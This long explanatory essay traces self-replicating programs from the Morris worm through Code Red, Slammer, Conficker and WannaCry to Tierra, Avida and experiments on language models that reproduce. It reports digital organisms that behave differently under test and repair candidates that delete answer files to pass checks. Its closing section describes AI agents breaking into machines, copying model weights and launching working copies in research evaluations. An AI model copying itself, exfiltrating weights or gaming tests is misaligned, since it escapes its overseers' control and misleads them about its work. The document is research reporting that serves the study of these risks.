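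Berkeley's programmers published a fix for the mail program just before 6 am on 3 November. They also suggested renaming a standard tool that the worm needed to assemble itself on each new machine, and this worked no matter how the worm had got in. By 9 am the next day, the teams at MIT and Berkeley had both reconstructed the worm's source code. The National Computer Security Center considered the worm largely purged within 48 hours, and most machines were back on the internet by 8 November. Spafford reports that infection attempts continued until early December, apparently from a few copies that were still running.

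No organisation was in charge of the response to the worm. Programmers who knew and trusted one another exchanged calls and messages. After another break-in at the end of November, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to future attacks.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Most accounts put the number of infected computers at 6,000, or a tenth of the internet. The figure comes from a television interview at MIT on the evening of 3 November. Eichin and Rochlis, who both analysed the worm there, report that two MIT officials said the internet had 60,000 machines and estimated that 10% of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 60,000 came from a talk by Mark Lottor at an engineering meeting the month before. The 10% was "a pure guess". Some journalists multiplied the two numbers and explained the calculation, but many reported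 only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

Infection rates varied so much between sites that even a correct figure for MIT would have been a poor guide to the rest of the network. The worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania, but none of them was vulnerable. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm "got to" most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that means infected, Stanford alone had more infections than the National Computer Security Center counted in the whole country at 4 am.

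Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. Fifteen years later, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, he cited "some estimates" of 3,000 to 6,000. The upper figure may come from the MIT guess. Orman estimates that the worm affected at least one computer in 20, so her minimum is roughly Spafford's original maximum. She also notes that nobody systematically mapped the spread, so a few thousand is about as precise as the evidence allows.

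### The conviction and the costs

A federal court in New York State convicted Morris in early 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally and without authorisation if this prevented their authorised use and caused losses of $1,000 or more. The United States Court of Appeals, Second Circuit, upheld the conviction in March 1991 in *United States of America v. Robert Tappan Morris* (1991). It ruled that the government had to prove that Morris meant to gain access, but not that he meant to prevent anyone from using a computer, so the conviction stood even if the overload was a miscalculation.

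Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cornell had already suspended him for at least a year. Spafford, who had warned in 1989 against excusing such acts, later told Computerwoche that the penalty was too harsh and that Morris should be considered for a pardon. Morris went on to become a professor at MIT, according to PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony*.

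The Court of Appeals put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Commonly quoted estimates of the total run from $100,000 to $10 million. They probably vary so widely because the number of infected machines is uncertain and staff time and lost research are hard to price.

The number of infections is also a poor measure of the disruption the worm caused. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent an estimated 500 working hours on it, although the worm attacked only one or two computers there. Managers at another institution were so frightened that they ordered every disk that had been online to be wiped. The wiping was unnecessary because the worm didn't damage files, but nobody could be sure of that until the program had been taken apart.

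### Growth without evolution

The worm could not plan ahead, but Morris anticipated a defence that administrators might try, and his countermeasure let copies accumulate. He failed to predict how often copies would reach the same machine, and after releasing the worm he could not correct its reinfection rate or recall it.

The copies did not vary in any way that their own copies could inherit. The worm carried one version for each make of computer, but Morris had written both before the release. Some copies lasted far longer than others because they had skipped the check, but they passed on the same program as any other copy, and each of their offspring again had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. The worm therefore did not meet Lewontin's condition of inheritance and could not evolve by natural selection. The copies still running in December were the same program that Morris had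 released, so the repairs published in early November could not stop working against it in the way that a drug can stop working against a tumour.

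## Later worms: faster spread, long survival and accidental stops

Most later worms, like Morris's, didn't change by themselves. Even so, some spread thousands of times faster than his, and one was still on nearly a million machines six years after it appeared.

### A useful worm at Xerox

The first worm known to have run out of control predates Morris's and was built for a useful purpose. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation*, describe programs they built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to use idle computers. The centre's network had over 100 computers of the same type, and many were idle at night. Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy, so the worm's carrying capacity was written into the program. If a segment stopped communicating, the others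 found an idle machine and sent it a copy.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. The next morning dozens of machines had crashed, and any that they restarted soon crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been damaged on its way between machines, so that each new machine crashed as soon as it started the copy. The worm would then still have been short of its target number of segments and would have gone on to the next machine, so the rule that normally kept it small would have kept it spreading.

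A broken cable could also make a worm grow. If the break separated the two segments of a worm, each treated the other as lost and started a replacement. When somebody reconnected the cable, the network had four segments instead of two.

Shoch and Hupp had prepared a special message to stop every copy. They sent it and all the copies stopped, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building. They later added a program that monitored the network and could shut down any worm that grew too large. After this early testing, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

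### Code Red's growth curve

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Microsoft had published a repair, or patch, on 26 June, but many owners had not installed it. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) measured the worm's spread by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. The worm tried addresses at random, so its copies kept sending messages to that block.

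The first version appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a programming error. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all of them tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly found machines that already had the worm or were not vulnerable. A version without this error began to spread on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

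Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to this outbreak, with the number of vulnerable machines as the carrying capacity. The growth rate r is the number of machines each infected one infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still clean. The best fit was r = 1.8, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes. At that rate, the infected share takes about five hours to go from 1% to 99%. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, give a longer doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes.

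A separate measurement, the peak infection rate, supports the faster figure. Logistic growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected. The worm then infects rN/4 machines an hour, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. With r at 1.8 and N at 359,000, that is about 2,700 a minute. Moore, Shannon and claffy recorded a peak of just over 2,000 a minute, though they lost part of their data around then. A doubling time of 37 minutes would imply a peak of only about 1,700 a minute.

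The worm had nearly run out of machines to infect when its copies stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time. They were programmed to switch from spreading to attacking the White House website on the 20th of each month. But some machines had the wrong date, and the worm kept spreading from them. These machines restarted the outbreak on 1 August, when the program allowed spreading again, and by midnight it had reached about 275,000 machines.

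The second outbreak grew more slowly, with r at about 0.7. A worm that searches at random finds targets at a rate proportional to how many there are, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly under 40% of the vulnerable machines remained. But Moore and colleagues had been testing a random 10,000 of the machines infected in July every day, and just before the worm returned, only 32% had the patch. With 68% still vulnerable, r should have been about 1.2. The survey measured patching more directly, so something besides patching probably also slowed the worm, perhaps internet providers blocking its traffic.

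The share of patched machines rose to 64% only after the worm had started spreading again, even though news outlets had widely reported that it was expected to return. Owners may have been slow to patch partly because many didn't know they were running a web server. In each time zone, the number of active infected machines rose at about 8 am and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers that people switched off when they went home.

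### Slammer and the limits of the network

Slammer spread far faster. It started on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), an early report by the same team. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and consider that a minimum. A patch had been available for about six months.

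Slammer spread quickly because each copy tried random addresses at a high rate. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines a random guess found one about once in 57,000 tries. *Slammer Worm Dissection* estimates that an average copy made about 4,000 tries a second early on. At that rate, a copy would find a new machine about every 14 seconds, and the number of copies would double about every ten seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, which is consistent with there being somewhat more than 75,000 vulnerable machines. Code Red made only about 11 tries a second because it had to wait for replies.

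After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together making some 55 million tries a second, and growth slowed sharply. If 75,000 copies had each kept up 4,000 tries a second, the total would have been 300 million. The network couldn't carry that much traffic, so each new copy mostly took capacity from the others. Slammer therefore ran short of network capacity before it ran short of new machines, which was what had slowed Code Red. The slowdown saved hardly any of the vulnerable machines, because even at the limited rate the worm found nearly all of them within minutes.

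Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic contributed to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of action. Many sites began to block it within an hour. That reduced the load on the network, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected.

A worm written to help can cause the same kind of harm. In August 2003, a worm called Welchia spread through the same Windows flaw as another worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster from the machines it reached and tried to install Microsoft's patch. But it generated so much traffic searching for more machines that it disrupted company and government networks.

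### Conficker: a worm its authors abandoned

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009 about a third of machines still lacked the patch. Infected machines checked a new list of web addresses every day for instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, blocked or took over these addresses. Most of the machines could then no longer reach the worm's authors and connected instead to the group's servers, which security researchers call sinkholes. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

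The sinkhole recorded the machines that contacted it, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used almost six years of these records to track the worm in 62 countries. The number of infected machines kept growing long after the worm's creators had lost control, because the worm didn't need them to spread. The number peaked in most countries around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the median country it fell 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. At that rate it takes nearly ten years to fall to 1% of the peak.

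Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. The security company DomainTools reported that over 700,000 addresses were contacting the sinkhole nearly seven years after the worm first appeared. Addresses are an imperfect measure of machines because many internet providers change their customers' addresses often, sometimes daily. Asghari and colleagues reduced this error by counting addresses hour by hour. Figures for Code Red have the same problem. In two weeks of August 2001, two million addresses sent out copies of that worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period.

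Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected machines and help them clean up. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. So few countries had a centre that the comparison could have missed a small effect. Internet providers may also have ignored the warnings because the worm seemed harmless without its authors. But a machine that still has Conficker after six years is probably open to other attacks. Of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, 15% also appeared in the records of Conficker infections, or 6% when the researchers compared the two sets of records day by day.

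### The web address that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypting people's files and demanding payment to unlock them. As with the earlier worms, a patch already existed. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it to track the worm, without knowing that this would stop it.

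The worm's author's reason for including the check is uncertain. A common explanation is that it was meant to detect test systems, which often answer requests to any address. The check worked like the emergency message at Xerox, except that nobody had planned for a stranger to use it. Registering the address did not unlock files or repair machines, and within days versions appeared with a different address or no working check. The stop gained time, but only patches removed the flaw that the worm exploited.

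### Machines that share a weakness

In September 2003 the security expert Dan Geer and six co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*, a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Computers running the same software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one works on nearly all of them. People call this the monoculture argument because farmers face a similar risk when they plant a single variety of a crop.

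Under the logistic model, if half of the machines vulnerable to Code Red had run different software without the flaw, the worm could have infected only half as many. Half as many of its attempts would have succeeded, so it would also have spread half as fast, doubling every 46 minutes instead of every 23.

Conficker provides some evidence from real networks. Asghari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between a country's peak infection rate and the share of its computers running the two main vulnerable versions of Windows. That share accounts for about 30% of the variation in peak infection rates between countries. Part of the correlation may come from wealth, since richer countries tend to have newer computers and may also maintain them better.

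A fast worm doesn't need a dominant product, which weakens the argument. *Slammer Worm Dissection* notes that attackers used to ignore groups of 20,000 machines or fewer because random tries hardly ever found them. With tries at Slammer's early rate, the number of infected machines would double about every 37 seconds even in a group that small. Attackers can also write a worm for several systems at once, as Morris did. Variety also means defenders must find and patch flaws in more products. Splitting machines between several systems limits how many a single flaw can expose, but doesn't reliably prevent outbreaks.

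### Do worms evolve?

The two versions of Code Red met all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection, though only for one difference: they generated addresses differently, their copies inherited that difference, and one version produced far more copies than the other. But the difference arose because a programmer had corrected a mistake.

People also wrote Conficker's variants, in response to particular defences. Early versions tried 250 web addresses a day. After the Working Group began to block these, Conficker's creators wrote a version that generated 50,000 a day, and two mistakes by the group in March 2009 let them install it on some of the machines that already had the worm. A mutation in a tumour can only reach the descendants of the cell where it arises, whereas Conficker's creators could change copies that were already running. They could also choose changes for their expected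 effects. Once they lost control of the worm, nobody was left to improve it.

Mirai infected internet-connected cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords, and its creators used these devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. In autumn 2016 one of them published its code, and other people edited it to attack more kinds of device. As the number of variants grew, they competed, since many removed rival programs from any device they took over. Each variant made identical copies of itself, so the variation came from programmers. Because Godfrey-Smith's account of natural selection also covers breeding, one can still reasonably describe the Mirai family as evolving.

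Some malicious programs do change by themselves. Polymorphic viruses randomly alter the appearance of their code with every copy, so that antivirus software can't recognise them by a fixed pattern. Although these changes resemble mutations, they don't affect what the program does, and they aren't inherited, because each copy gets a new appearance. So if a scanner detects half of the variants, the next generation of copies is just as easy to detect as the last.

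Accidental changes that later copies inherit are rare in ordinary software. Computers check for errors when they transfer files, and most random changes to a program break it, as probably happened at Xerox. The best-known exceptions occurred in the 1990s, when viruses spread through Microsoft Word documents as sets of small programs called macros. Sometimes a virus lost a macro through a copying fault, or picked one up from another virus that happened to be in the same document, and the altered set continued to spread.

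In 2012 the antivirus company Bitdefender reported finding many worms that were infected with viruses. A virus that infects any program on a machine will also infect a worm's file, and when the worm copies that file, it copies the virus too. The pair can then spread by both routes, although nobody designed the combination.

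## Programs that evolve: from Tierra to small language models

Random changes usually break ordinary software, so the biologist Thomas Ray designed a machine language, with only 32 instructions, in which a program is more likely to still work after a change. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes what happened when a self-copying program ran in this language on a simulated computer called Tierra.

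Ray used a simulation partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. The real computer handled Tierra's programs only as data, like the text of a document.

### Tierra's parasites

Tierra's memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single 80-instruction program, called the ancestor. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. The simulator gave each program a small slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was 80% full, the simulator began deleting programs, mostly the oldest, though programs that caused errors were deleted sooner. The ancestor's descendants reached that limit at about 375 programs.

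Ray also made the simulator flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3 to 8% of new 80-instruction programs contained a copying error. If the error wasn't fatal, the program passed it on to its own copies.

Programs of only 45 instructions usually appeared within the first few million steps, and a single flipped bit could produce one. Ray's language marks places in a program with short patterns, and the flipped bit turned the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the one that marks the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program called the copying routine, the system ran the nearest one, often in a neighbouring program.

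These parasites took less time to copy than their hosts, which gave them an advantage in runs where every program got equal slices of time. Spiegelman's RNA had lost its genes for much the same reason, but the experimenters supplied its enzyme, while the parasites relied on the copying routine of the programs they were crowding out. When hosts became scarce, many parasites were too far from one to reproduce. The simulator deleted these parasites because their failed calls caused errors, and the hosts recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

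Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and programs of that length dominated some runs for long periods. Parasites kept appearing and failing to spread until a 51-instruction type overcame the resistance. Ray tested 15 versions of the 51-instruction parasite against one resistant host, and only one of the 15 could persist.

Other hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite called the copying routine of one of these hosts, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the host. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar ones, and then 27-instruction cheats that sat between such neighbours and captured control as it passed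 from one to the other.

Ray had not designed any of this into the ancestor, which he wrote to debug the simulator. But the parasites depended on his decision to let programs run one another's code, and the advantage of being short depended on how he divided processor time. When he gave longer programs proportionally more time, the programs in these communities stayed around 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then shifted abruptly to between 400 and 800.

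Two communities later died out. Their programs had grown to 700 to 1,400 instructions while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so a copy of 1,000 instructions contained 0.4 to 1 copying errors on average. Ray thought hardly any program could still produce a faithful copy.

### Programs that stopped copying under test

In Avida, a later system of the same kind, programs also compete for memory and processor time, but they can get extra time by doing simple logical calculations on numbers that the system supplies. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) treats evolution in Avida as real Darwinian evolution, not a simulation of it, because the programs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions.

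Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how Avida's programs cope with a high mutation rate, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation, run the mutant alone in a test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that copying speeds stayed level at first and then rose anyway.

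This happened because the test environment gave every program the same input numbers. By then, some programs in the population stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers and copied quickly when they received others.

Programs could evolve to pass Ofria's test without any ability to recognize that they were being tested. Suppose that 10,000 different mutations speed up copying, and that 9,999 of them do so whatever the input. The test deletes those 9,999 mutants. The last one is faster only with inputs that the test doesn't use, so it passes. Outside the test, it out-reproduces the programs around it, which are slower because the test has deleted the other fast ones.

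Ofria then gave the test random inputs from the same range that programs normally received. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Some programs now did the rewarded calculations only part of the time, at random, so a program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Only new mutants took the test, so exact copies of a survivor were never tested. Ofria finally replaced the separate test by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the population itself and deleting any program that would have out-reproduced its ancestors.

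Much the same can happen when people decide which programs to copy. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, gives more offspring to the candidates that pass more tests. In one experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. Because of a flaw in the test, it and all its competitors then got perfect scores. In other experiments, candidates got around a limit on processor use by sleeping forever.

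Lehman and colleagues chose surprising stories from 90 that researchers had sent in, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. The explanation of Ofria's case is still convincing, because changing the test inputs reduced the effect and measuring speed in the population itself ended it.

### Self-copying code from random bytes

Ray started with a program that could already copy itself, as do Avida's usual experiments. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and cut it in two. No program got a score, and the number of programs never changed.

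Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in about 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, because many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes.

Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. Replicators present by chance from the beginning don't explain most takeovers either. When the researchers added a hand-written replicator to the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. If 40% of the soups had contained a working replicator from the beginning, about 88 in 1,000 should have been taken over that early, but only 3 were. Most replicators must have formed later, as programs overwrote parts of themselves and of one another.

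The set-up made this much easier than it sounds. Two of the language's ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another, and others repeat a stretch of code. The system also kept placing a second program next to the first, where the first could overwrite it. A program needed only a few of these instructions in the right order to copy itself over its neighbour.

Other languages gave very different results. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the neighbouring program, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. Among 131,072 random programs, about 512 would start with that byte. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it takes 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Neither version produced a replicator in billions of executions, though a hand-written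 one often took over once they added it. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular program is about one in 10⁶⁰. Other programs of that length might also work, so the true odds may be better, but length is still a plausible reason for the failure. The researchers don't yet have a general theory of which languages allow replicators to arise.

### How a language model can reproduce

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training on text. Copying the file of weights copies the model, and AI agents have done this in tests. But the copies are identical, so they multiply without evolving, as copies of the Morris worm did.

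Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a preprint from November 2026, compares this with four other ways in which a model could reproduce.

| Way of reproducing | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Writing a program that trains a new model | The program | Errors in writing it out | Evolves, in very small models |
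| Copying the weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Dies out, stops changing, or improves slightly and stalls |
| Teaching a new model | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Passes on the program almost exactly, but only part of the knowledge |
| Copying the weights, then training the copy further | The weights and a collection of texts | Changes to the texts | Untested |

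The models that evolved in these experiments were tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. One of the smallest ready-trained models, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 600 million.

In the second row of the table, the parent writes out a computer program, which Hintze calls its genome. The surrounding system, "the box", runs the program, which builds an untrained model and trains it to write out the same program. The box then gives the new model the prompt "Let there be life!" and picks each character of the reply at random according to the model's probabilities. The reply is the next genome. The genome serves both as instructions for building the child and as the text that the child learns. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed the same double use for self-reproducing machines.

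The box supplies the computer and does the sampling, but it never corrects a genome. It also blocks access to the network and to the parent's files, so a child can't copy its parent's weights.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. It also wrote and ran the code for the experiments, and Hintze reviewed its work. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies of their parent, which corresponds to about one wrong character in 5,400. Every error was fatal. One, for example, caused the new model to be saved under a name that the box didn't look for.

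To test whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added comments to the genome, which the computer copies but does not execute. In one child, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling. The models therefore met Lewontin's conditions of variation and inheritance.

### Selection for better copying

To test the remaining condition, differences in fitness, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier. Its genome included 48 comment lines that set how the next model would be trained, so an error there could make copying slightly better or worse without breaking the program. Each model could use 40 trillion calculations per generation. The founder used 15.6 trillion for its own training, and each offspring took another trillion, so it could produce 24. Only about 5.5% of them, or just over one, were exact copies.

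The population nearly collapsed in the first three generations after the founders, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 models could reproduce. Then two mutations spread, each disabling a pair of the comment lines. One made the models slightly larger and the other made them learn faster. After 16 generations, 88 models could reproduce, all of them carried both mutations, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies. The experiment shows that selection can improve such a replicator, but not how reliably, because there was only one population and a computer fault had wiped out the offspring of 39 founders.

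An earlier population had gone extinct because the box selected only for copying speed. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model was so much faster than the others that the box selected it as the parent 99 times out of 100. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, with the box keeping the better child at each step. In one lineage, selected for accurate copying that took little computation, the computation per copy fell by a factor of more than 20,000. The models lost the part of the network that relates characters to one another, because reproducing one fixed text doesn't require it. This lineage also carried a short story that had no effect on copying, and in 300 steps the story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title.

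Another lineage carried 64 letters that controlled how it played a simple game of catching narrow blocks and avoiding wide ones. By design, the program varied little except those letters during training, changing about four per child. Selection for game score took the lineage from 47.5% to a perfect score in 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor. The same search progressed about as fast without a language model, so the model provided a way to copy the letters but no special skill at improving them. Traits that the box did not select for still decayed. By step 97, the part of the program that varied the letters had itself mutated and could no longer produce three of the 12 letters it was meant to use.

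### Why twelve populations stopped mutating

Training a new model for every child takes a lot of computation, so in the third arrangement the child inherits its parent's weights directly. The parent writes out a program that copies its weights and randomly changes a few weights in the copy. Errors in that text affect how the child is made, but only the changes to the weights are inherited. The text also contains the letters used to play the block game, and models with higher scores have more offspring.

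Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one of a model's 10,761 weights changed per copy, while at the lowest only about one copy in 30 had any change. Most populations at the highest rate died out. Code makes up more than two thirds of the text, so most mutations that altered the text damaged the model's ability to reproduce, and the damage built up faster than selection removed it. At every rate, the models that could still reproduce improved only modestly in the game, from 50% to an average of between 57 and 60%.

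Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each one, the models had independently begun to write the characters "#0" in the middle of the line that changed the weights. Python ignores everything after a # on a line, so the program copied the weights without changing them.

Selection favours a non-mutating model because none of its children has a new, fatal mutation. Suppose that 10% of the children of its mutating rivals can't reproduce. The ratio of non-mutating to mutating models then grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, each generation, and a type that starts at 1% of the population reaches half in about 44 generations. A population that has stopped mutating can't improve any further, but this doesn't stop non-mutating models from spreading, because selection acts only on current differences in reproduction. Living organisms also tend to evolve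 lower mutation rates, but the rates never reach zero.

Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving no offspring to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out. The extinctions at the lowest mutation rate are not very informative, because about 97% of copies would be identical to their parents by chance and the rule alone would remove them. Those at the highest rate are more informative, because only about a third of copies would be identical.

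These results come from one way of mutating the weights, and Hintze leaves open whether a better design could keep evolving. The lineage that mastered the block game had an easier task because its mutations fell mainly on the letters for the game and the box favoured the best of 20 children at each step.

### What teaching passes on, and what it costs

Hintze then chose Qwen3-0.6B because it had learned more than its genome contains. Its makers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. No genome could contain all that text, and the model can't recite it, so the child has to learn from whatever its parent writes.

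Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze trained it to reproduce one verbatim. When the box runs this program, the parent generates a large amount of text. A new model of the same design, which starts with random weights, then learns to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. At intervals it also trains on the genome.

The child learned the genome well. Once the parent had written about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child wrote for its own offspring worked, and many were exact copies. The child inherited far less of its parent's general ability. At 2 billion tokens, its margin over chance on seven standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. For example, if the parent scored 65% on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, the child would score about 38%.

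More teaching would help, but it isn't clear by how much. The curve Hintze fitted levels off at 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data just as well. He measured only one generation in full. A genome from one of the children did train a grandchild, but he did not measure what the grandchild knew. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original's.

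Making the 2-billion-token child took about two days on a rented Nvidia H200 processor, for $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Teaching each child with 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and producing 100 children on a single consumer card would take roughly four and a half years. Using many cards in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

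Larger models would need even more computing time. Hintze asked other language models to write a working genome from a description of the box. Five of nine leading models succeeded, but the smallest successful model of any kind had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B. If computing time per token rises in proportion to size, teaching a child of that model with 2 billion tokens would take about 90 days on one H200, and a larger model would probably need more tokens as well.

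Copying the weights and then training the copy further would avoid most of this expense. The child would start with everything its parent had learned, and the texts used to train it further could vary and be inherited. Hintze did not test this method and knows of no experiment in which such a collection of texts has been inherited, mutated and selected.

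## AI systems that copy themselves in tests

An AI agent with control of two computers can in principle copy its model's weights from one to the other and start a copy of itself there. Several research groups have tested whether agents can do this in practice. In their main experiments, the researchers told the agents to copy or spread, so the success rates measure ability and are only weak evidence of whether an agent would copy itself unprompted. For the model to keep spreading, its copies must also be able to copy themselves.

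### Copying onto a machine that is already open

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the component skills a model would need to copy itself. Its RepliBench tests (2025) cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the computer that holds them, setting up a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

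That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds once in 15 tries would score about 50%. If four steps each had a one-in-15 success rate, all four would succeed on the first try about once in 50,000 runs. RepliBench scored its tasks separately, so it doesn't show how often a model could complete them in sequence.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence. Its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success in over half of the trials with two models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) then tested 32 agents, each built on a different model. The team told each agent to replicate itself on a second virtual machine and supplied the login details, but no instructions for the steps in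 between. They also left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent software were both running on the second machine and could answer a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials, though a later passage of the paper counts nine. The two best succeeded seven times. One model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 agents may also have had the ability, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time.

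OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models, which ranked higher on general benchmarks, completed only a few of the tasks needed for replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to bring out everything the models could do. They couldn't confirm this because the companies had not published enough detail about their agent software.

The Fudan agents had permission to use the second machine, so they didn't have to break in. The trials also ended once the copy responded. The copy could presumably have made another, since it had the same weights and software, and the 2024 paper includes a case study of a chain of copies.

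### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the security research group Palisade Research, required the agent to break into the second machine. They made this easy by having each target run a website with a single planted weakness, run no defensive software, and store login details where a successful intruder could find them. They named the target for the agent and told it to install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent.

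In the best-known result, the success rate of Claude agents at installing a different model rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, because outside users can run Claude only as a hosted service and have no access to its weights. Agents running on Qwen copied their own weights.

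| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Runs | Full control of target | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

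All three Claude models took control of the target almost every time. The improvement from 6% to 81% came from the later steps, moving a very large file and getting the copied model to run. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers link the improvement to better hacking and coding, but this target was too easy to show progress in hacking.

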